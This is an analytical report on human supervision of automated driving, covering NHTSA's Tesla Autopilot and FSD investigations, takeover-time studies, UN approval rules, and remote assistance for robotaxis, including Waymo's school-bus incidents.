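NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes from its analysis, so neither the total nor the count of 29 fatal crashes measures the harm that Autopilot did. The 211 frontal crashes, in which 14 people died, are the most relevant to supervision. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. The attentive driver in the earlier lorry example needed 3.8 seconds to notice the danger and brake to a stop.

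In 82% of the 135 crashes where the data showed what the drivers did, they either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. Yet they had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. This is the most damaging finding in the investigation, because it means drivers could pass the checks without supervising the car. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

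NHTSA asked other manufacturers for information, tested their cars and found that Tesla was an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few restrictions on where and how Autopilot could operate. This comparison was NHTSA's answer to the argument, which defenders of Autopilot could make, that people who drive manually also hit things they should have seen. Like Uber's crash count, NHTSA's review leaves out the errors that drivers caught.

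Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted when they tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. In the 111 accidental overrides, the car stopped steering but kept its speed, and some drivers apparently did not realise that they had to steer. Of the 55 overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 led to a crash within five seconds.

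For *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), IIHS surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation about videos of highway driving. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept steering when the driver made small adjustments, while GM's and Tesla's stopped. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than GM and Tesla owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when the video showed a pickup and trailer running along the lane line, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving. Each group included one brand that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so that rule alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But owners chose their own cars, and they may not drive the way they said they would.

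The same survey found that most owners thought their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did. Names and advertising add to this confusion. Tesla told drivers to supervise constantly but called its system Autopilot, which NHTSA said suggests that the driver is not in control. Most competitors used words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA did not measure how much the name contributed to the crashes, and a warning every few kilometres should correct some of the false impression. However, if the car accepts a nudge of the wheel as proof of supervision, its behaviour still suggests, like the name and contrary to the manual, that constant supervision is unnecessary.

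### The recall, and twenty crashes after it

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars and took the form of new software. In its filing Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse by drivers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five changes:

- **Accidental overrides:** an optional setting makes the car drop speed control as well as steering when the driver overrides it, so that it slows noticeably.
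- **Use away from highways:** the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic controls.
- **Looking away at once:** it monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- **Repeated inattention:** drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
- **Small warnings:** the text is larger and higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

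Given the driver who was locked out 12 times, the week's suspension is the most promising of these measures because it lasts beyond a single trip. It also penalizes drivers for getting frequent warnings as well as for ignoring them, which makes it harder to keep looking away and respond just before the timer runs out.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and, the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counted 20 crashes of updated cars, with no recorded injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all the earlier types of crash had recurred. NHTSA tested the cars at its test centre with the cabin camera covered, and could find no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. The setting that addressed accidental overrides was off by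 default on existing cars, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the stricter monitoring that follows activation, and had released updates outside the recall to address crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes.

Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million cars do not show that the recall failed, because even a very good remedy would not prevent every crash, and the count was reported without the distance driven. The covered-camera test is stronger but narrower evidence. It shows that part of the improvement depended on a sensor that a driver can block with tape.

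According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars had received the new software by the January report, or 98.8% of the total. Almost any mechanical recall would have a lower completion rate. But the figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers are paying attention.

That may have happened in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, when a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, turned on. Investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If his account is right, the monitoring failed to deal with a driver who was making no attempt to supervise. NHTSA's query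 about the recall did not cover Full Self-Driving, but NHTSA (2026) is separately examining whether the system warns drivers in time when poor visibility impairs its cameras.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

Tesla could sell Autopilot for years before a regulator ruled on its attention checks, because US manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. NHTSA opened its investigation more than two years before the recall. NHTSA's second batch of crashes, from August 2022 to August 2023, included 68 frontal crashes, four of them fatal. All 68 happened after the agency had upgraded the investigation.

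Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including those of the European Union, require official approval before a manufacturer can sell a car. Since 2024, UN Regulation 171 has set common requirements for driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. To be approved, a system must monitor the driver and escalate its warnings if the driver remains disengaged. Because this review happens before sale, regulators would probably question a design as weak as the early Autopilot checks sooner.

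Prior approval relies on tests before sale. Like an IIHS rating, such a test can establish that a warning appears on time when a trained person looks away, but it would miss the changes in behaviour that the adaptation studies found over weeks. An authority would have to follow ordinary owners after the sale to see those changes, and software updates can alter the system in the meantime. The American approach at least produced a detailed record of how people behaved in real crashes, though no experiment could justify the harm involved.

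### Whether any of this prevents crashes

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from other cars while the driver watches for everything else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says there is no evidence that this makes driving safer. It classes partial automation as a convenience feature, unlike automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. In an interview for Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an IIHS vice president said the institute's data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Insurers would benefit from a feature that reduced claims, so their scepticism carries some weight.

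Tesla publishes figures that appear to show the opposite, usually as miles driven per crash with and without Autopilot. These figures generally count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive safety device. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record, and Tesla does not learn of every severe crash, since the car may have no mobile signal or a broken antenna. These gaps make the absolute numbers too favourable, but they would not by themselves distort the comparison if they affected driving with and without Autopilot equally.

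Where people use Autopilot matters more. Suppose a feature has no effect on safety, and that cars crash once every 4 million km on motorways and once every million km on other roads. Drivers do 90% of their automated distance on motorways, but only 30% of their manual distance. Over 100 million km of each, automated driving will result in 32.5 crashes and manual driving in 77.5, so the feature will appear to prevent 58% of crashes. A fair comparison has to match the type of road, and preferably also the weather, the age of the car and the kind of person who buys it.

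It is even harder to establish whether partial automation with *good* monitoring reduces crashes, because no system in the 2024 ratings had good monitoring. The ratings also have not shown that cars with better scores crash less. But the case for strict monitoring doesn't depend on this evidence, because if partial automation brings no safety benefit, people who drive manually to avoid an irritating system lose only convenience. A manufacturer that objects to frequent warnings on safety grounds would first have to show that its automation is safer than the driver it replaces.

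The recall could provide some of the missing evidence, since it changed the monitoring in two million cars while the owners stayed the same. NHTSA's letter asked Tesla for the weekly distances driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and for counts of warnings and suspensions. Together with crash reports, these data could be used to compare crash rates before and after the change. Tesla's separate updates for wet roads and turning lanes may also have affected crash rates, so the most useful figure would be the rate of frontal crashes on dry highways when the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard.

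## How long a driver needs to take back control

A driver can respond to every attention warning and still be looking at a phone when the car meets something it cannot handle. The driver then has to return to manual control, known as a takeover, in the time available. Putting hands on the wheel is one of the quicker steps in a takeover.

### From the warning to a steady car

A takeover begins when the driver notices a warning or the hazard itself. The driver looks up at the road and moves hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals, then works out what is happening, chooses whether to brake or steer, and acts. The takeover ends when the car is on a steady path that the driver intended, which may be several seconds after the driver first touches the brake. Most researchers stop measuring before then. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues,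 2019) defines takeover time as the interval between the request, or the critical event, and the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button.

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues looked at several of these stages separately. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. They told the participants the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. At the same moment, the car in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, either 5 or 7 seconds ahead. A comparison group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound. The table gives averages, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) in brackets.

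| | 5 seconds' notice | 7 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Automated drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² (3.29) | 5.67 m/s² (3.94) |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² (1.52) | 1.78 m/s² (0.46) |

In later measurements by the same research group, with the same two warning times, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and first touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. They therefore touched the wheel roughly half a second to a second before doing anything deliberate with it.

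Drivers put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. Reaching for the wheel is a single practised movement, which a driver can start as soon as the alert tone sounds, before knowing why it sounded. To understand the traffic, the driver has to look ahead, in the mirrors and over the shoulder, and judge how fast other vehicles are moving. A driver who has not been following the road starts this process with no knowledge of the traffic.

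The drivers in the simulator often acted before they had checked the traffic around them. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds to take over from automation stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Even drivers given 7 seconds to take over braked and steered harder than people who had been driving by hand and had only 5. The groups were small, and peak acceleration did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two automated groups, so the experiment is better evidence that automation worsens the manoeuvre than that two more seconds improve it.

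### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers given 7 seconds to take back control started to brake about a second later than drivers given 5 seconds. They used roughly half of the extra time to decide what to do and the other half for the manoeuvre. It is therefore hard to give a single figure for the time a driver needs, because the answer depends partly on how long the experimenter allowed.

Drivers can be very slow to take back control when there is no emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in ordinary motorway conditions, either while reading a newspaper or while monitoring the car. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower and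 varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designers for working from average times, since many drivers need longer than the average.

The same pair had reviewed 25 earlier studies, mostly of urgent takeovers. Zhang and colleagues report that the average takeover time in that review was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to take over, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7. Zhang and colleagues' own analysis covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. In one study they cite, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

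They compared conditions within studies, then across studies, and finally combined the two in one statistical model. All three methods agreed that people take over faster when:

- the situation is urgent
- they have no device in their hands and no visual task
- they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment
- the request comes as sound or vibration, not just as a light.

Age had no consistent effect on how long drivers took to regain control. The average and spread of these times rose together, so a condition that slows the typical driver, such as holding a phone, probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

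Urgent experiments measure how soon people can act under pressure, while the times from relaxed ones also include people finishing what they were doing, such as reading a paragraph. Neither directly shows how much warning is safe, so researchers have to look at how the manoeuvre turned out. In an experiment summarised by iMotions, a company that sells research software, participants watched a video until they had to take over and deal with a road hazard. Few did so safely with 2 seconds' notice, but most did with 5 or 8. According to one earlier review discussed by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

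### What a simulator leaves out

Nearly all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. The lack of danger could make drivers slower to take over, since they have no reason to hurry, or more willing to swerve. Gold and colleagues also warn that their acceleration figures come from simulated physics and may differ from those on a real road.

Other features of the experiments probably made drivers respond faster than owners would. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and practice speeds people up, whereas an owner might go months without a request. Gold and colleagues' participants had an average age of 27 and worked for a carmaker. Their automated drive lasted a quarter of an hour, while an owner might be on a three-hour trip home after work.

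The simulated car in their experiment also detected its limit every time and issued its takeover request on schedule, but on a real road the driver may have to take over without a request.

### What eight-tenths of a second costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stationary hazard comes into view 120 metres ahead, and the car does not respond. Braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier lorry example, takes about 64 metres. That leaves the driver 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to start braking. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds, close to the average in the urgent studies that allowed 6 seconds, travels 81 metres before braking and has 39 metres left. The car then reaches the hazard at √(900 − 2 × 7 × 39), or about 19 metres per second.

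| Braking starts after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 2.05 s | 58.5 m | Hits at 9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 2.7 s | 39 m | Hits at 19 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 4.0 s | 0 m | Hits at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

The hazard in this example is 4 seconds away. Participants who had 4 seconds needed an average of 2.05 seconds to take back control, and a driver who was equally fast here would still crash. Taking 2.7 seconds instead of 2.05 doubles the impact speed and more than quadruples the collision energy. Some of these drivers might avoid the crash by steering around the hazard, provided the next lane is empty and they have checked it.

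A planned request gives the driver more time. If the car has to hand over at a motorway exit, its map can supply the location far in advance. At 30 metres per second, Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver would travel 771 metres before taking control. A car with a good map could make the request that early for an exit, but not for debris that its sensors detect at 200 metres.

The hardest case is a failure that the car does not detect. No warning tone sounds, so the driver has to infer the failure from the car's behaviour, and often the only clue is that the car has not slowed down. Suppose the car normally brakes for stationary traffic at 4 m/s², so that at 30 m/s it would start braking 112 metres away. A driver who waits until that point to see whether it will brake has 1.6 seconds left to start braking hard. Drivers who trust the automation therefore have less time to react, even when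 they are watching the road.

### Two investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has been investigating failures of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. One investigation concerns cameras that lose sight of the road in glare, fog or dust, and the other cars that break traffic laws.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | October 2025 |
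| Crashes when opened or upgraded | 9 | 14 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| People injured | 1 | 23 |
| Cars covered | About 3.2 million | About 2.9 million |

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA closed the first stage of the visibility case with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which found that in the crashes it reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

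A driver cannot tell what the camera has missed, even though, as Tesla could fairly answer, an attentive driver can see fog as well as any camera can. A driver wearing sunglasses, with the visor lowered, may see the car in front clearly enough and have no reason to suspect that FSD has lost it. A warning just before impact then leaves no time for even the quick stages of a takeover.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By its own analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Newsday (2026) reported a stronger claim, that Tesla told regulators the update would have prevented those three. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it said that its concerns extended to the updated software, that it did not know which cars had the update, and that it would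 examine six more incidents. It also thought that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

In the traffic cases, the driver has to react to something the car does rather than something it fails to do. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including six crashes in which a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light, at least some of them after stopping completely. In other incidents, cars crossed into oncoming lanes or went straight on from a turn-only lane. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA said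 that some lane changes into oncoming traffic appeared to leave little opportunity to intervene. Many of the 58 are unverified complaints, and the agency opened the case partly to find out how often such incidents happen.

A driver can have very little time to take over when the car pulls away from a red light, and many people would feel safe looking down while stopped there. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and cross traffic passes 5 metres beyond the stop line, the car reaches that traffic in 2.2 seconds. The attentive driver from this report's first worked example, who brakes after 1.7 seconds, stops a little over a metre short. The distracted driver, who needs 3.2 seconds, is in the cross traffic before braking.

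Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. That fix does not show whether the same fault exists at other intersections. Newsday still listed the red-light case among Tesla's open investigations in March 2026. The visibility case is further along, and its upgrade could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Tesla did not immediately respond to either outlet's request for comment on the upgrade.

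Tesla has since begun releasing a new version of the software, which it says makes critical interventions 25 times less frequent. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline for the comparison. The article also describes a new display with arrows showing FSD's planned turns. The arrows might partly address the complaint about missing warnings, but they appear on the centre screen, so a driver has to look away from the road to read them.

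### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

A Level 3 car allows the driver to look away, so it cannot depend on the driver to react in two seconds. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads in countries that apply it. The regulation took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the maximum to 130 km/h.

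For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned one, such as missing lane markings, it must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. The warning must intensify within four seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and must still brake or take other emergency action to avoid a collision. This is the main safeguard, because the driver's delay no longer directly reduces the time left to prevent harm.

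If the driver has not taken over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its fallback stop, unless a severe failure forces it to act at once. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows, normally at no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 300 metres during the wait and another 112 while braking at that rate. The whole sequence would take 17.5 seconds, so a driver as slow as the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study would take over only after the car had stopped on the motorway. An insistent alarm would probably prompt most people to respond sooner than the non-urgent requests in that study did.

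The regulation also partly addresses drivers who take the wheel before they are ready. When a driver responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, the car may hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. A driver can pass this check without having noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. If the car doesn't detect its own failure, as happened with FSD in poor visibility, it won't make the request, so the ten seconds can't help.

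### Which Level 3 cars are still on sale

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems but have left them off their newest flagships. Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the refreshed S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and owners paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the hardware. After the Tesla case was upgraded in March, Land Line still described Drive Pilot as available to US consumers, which could be true of older cars but not of the new S-Class.

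BMW doesn't offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series either. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that the company cited weak demand but was continuing development. The Polish news site Interia reported in *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* that BMW also blamed the cost of development and of meeting regulations. Even in Germany, Mercedes's Drive Pilot was limited to 95 km/h, too slow for most people to want to use it on an open autobahn.

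Mercedes and BMW are now concentrating on Level 2 systems that do more of the driving. Mercedes' replacement for Drive Pilot handles city streets as well as highways, and BMW's new iX3 can change lanes by itself at up to 130 km/h. These systems are more capable than Drive Pilot was, but drivers must keep watching the road.

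## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A Level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, so the companies that run such cars employ people elsewhere to help when one gets stuck. Most of these people give remote assistance, sending the car information or advice while it keeps driving itself. A few can also drive remotely by controlling the steering, braking or speed. Remote drivers must respond much faster than assistants because they have to react to a changing road over a mobile connection. An assistant can take several seconds to answer a question, as long as the car is safe while it waits.

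In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about this work. Their replies explain how the job is done, although the companies withheld a lot of information and had an interest in making their cars sound independent.

### From the car's question to its next move

When a driverless vehicle's software encounters something ambiguous, the vehicle slows or stops if it has to and sends a question to remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) mentions an unusual road closure as an example for Aurora's driverless lorries. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the system passes the question to an available agent certified for that type of request. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents don't watch cars between requests, so the agent first sees the scene when the request arrives.

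The information the agent gets depends on the company. At Motional, the car sends the agent its proposed plan, and the agent can use the car's outside cameras and sensors but gets no picture or sound from the cabin. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up.

The agent may answer a factual question, approve the plan or suggest another path. In Motional's example, something blocks a pick-up area and the agent proposes two lane changes to get around it. The car then checks the proposal against its own sensors, and can reject it or wait. Waymo cites a video in which a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path, then went ahead once the road was clear.

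Waymo says that a request takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before an agent replies. If nobody replies, the car has to find a safe place to stop. For instance, an Aurora lorry would pull off the freeway. If advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional can send someone to the car.

Agents get a prompt when there is a decision to make, so they avoid the boredom of watching a reliable machine. But they start with no knowledge of the scene and have only a few seconds to get a feel for it, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for their plant. Waymo also judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which gives them a reason to hurry.

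The car's own check on advice from remote staff is also limited. It can reject a suggested path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. But if it sends staff a factual question that its software couldn't settle, it may have little to check their answer against.

Remote assistance cannot prevent a sudden collision. In January 2026 a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

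### Driving a car from a desk

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may take over the driving on public roads. They may do so only as a last resort, starting from a standstill, and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets them get a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with its steering at a fixed angle, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

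Delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote assistance. Suppose the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to reach the car. In that half-second, the car travels 2.2 metres at 10 mph or 45 centimetres at 2 mph, not counting the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA describe five collisions that happened while someone was driving the car remotely. The table combines details from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026).

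| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Kerb and metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

A safety monitor was in the car in the first two cases, and in the first the monitor had asked for help because the car would not continue. In the four crashes where the speed is known, the car was not exceeding Tesla's speed limit, which probably kept the damage small.

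*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a later review of the same data by the blogger Motorhead (2026), still found five such crashes among 43 robotaxi reports. Two of the five reports did not identify a remote operator in the field meant for it, so a search of that field would have missed them. The other three did, including file 13781-15395, which Walford (2026) had picked out in July in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, which both say they don't allow it.

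Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators drive, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate, though five crashes look bad for a rarely used measure. A high rate wouldn't prove that the operators drive worse than the software, because they take over in tight places where the software couldn't continue, such as a gap between a concrete mixer and a parked car. The alternative is to leave the car where it is and send someone, which is slow and may block the road.

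### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), together with answers to follow-up questions. The table shows one-way delays between car and agent, in milliseconds.

| Company | Where the staff work | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Withheld | Withheld |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | 500 |
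| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not stated |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not stated |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | Not stated |
| Zoox | United States | Not stated | 333 |

Markey objected most strongly to Waymo's overseas staff. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company had staff abroad, and the only other agents without American licences were a few at Motional who could not get one because of a disability. Markey argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test, and that distance adds delay.

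Waymo replied that its Philippine agents train on local US road rules, requalify every six months and don't handle the most complex cases, which go to a team in the United States. The best evidence would be a comparison of error rates at each site for the same type of question. Waymo could probably produce one, since it logs every exchange and audits samples.

The argument about delay is weaker. The research that Markey's office cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make *remote driving* dangerous, but the office concedes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Working from the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds to a round trip, which hardly matters if the whole exchange takes several seconds. Time spent waiting for a free agent could matter a great deal, but the published delay figures don't include it.

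Every company refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and also immaterial, since the cars resolve most of their requests themselves. That would be a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what the car did. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This may indicate progress, but the share could have fallen without the total number of interactions falling, and Motional did not give the total.

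Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. In 2025, Waymo commissioned the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against an industry consortium's code of practice, and the programme passed.

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before any remote agent was known to be involved. In Atlanta in September 2025, one stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around it, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road.

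Waymo traced the problem to a software fault and said it had updated every car by 17 November. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now did better around school buses than human drivers (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The district recorded at least one more violation after 17 November. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating". On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. The remedy was the update it had already installed.

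The wrong answer mentioned in the first section came at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, within the hours the district had wanted kept clear. A bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came the other way and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

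A stopped Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

Markey's office raised three possibilities: that the agent had no US licence, that the agent saw an outdated picture because of a delay, and that the car should have rejected the agent's answer. The known facts count against the first two.

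The NTSB has not said what licence the agent held, but the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences concerns its staff in the Philippines. In any case, the agent only had to say whether the signals were on. That required no knowledge of the law, and someone who has never driven could do it from a good picture.

Delay is an even less likely cause. The car had already stopped when it sent the question, and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so even a picture five seconds old would have shown much the same scene. Picture quality might matter more, because a strobing light can look dark in a single frame and a small or blurred image could hide a stop arm. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at it.

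The remaining step is the car's acceptance of the answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions, but even if this is true, it may not help here. The manoeuvre was illegal and dangerous even if no vehicle or child was in the car's path, since the danger was that a child might step out.

A wrong "No" would also be much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", since it could have killed a child rather than kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute. The car could therefore require a second agent to confirm a "No", or treat a detected stop arm as a block that no agent may lift.

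The recall was for a software fault, so it may not have addressed wrong answers from agents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused them. If many followed the Austin pattern, Waymo will need to change how its cars use agents' answers as well as how they recognise buses.

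Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that record cars that pass them, while the reports from Atlanta came from people who happened to be watching.

### A thousand cars and twelve agents

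A single wrong answer affects one street, but a shortage of agents can affect a whole city. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds for each request. The work keeps this many agents busy on average:

**1,000 requests × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds = 8.3 agents.**

The company puts 12 staff on duty to leave some slack. If requests arrive at random and the time each takes varies around that average, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives about an 18% chance that a request has to wait, and an average wait of 1.4 seconds across all requests. A manager would conclude from these figures that the service is well staffed.

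If a power failure darkens the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars request help at once, twelve agents need 1,000 × 30 ÷ 12 = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, to clear the queue. The average car waits about 21 minutes. A backlog can also build without a sudden surge. Twelve agents can handle 1,440 requests an hour, so if each car sends 1.5 an hour, the queue keeps growing until the cars send fewer requests or more agents arrive.

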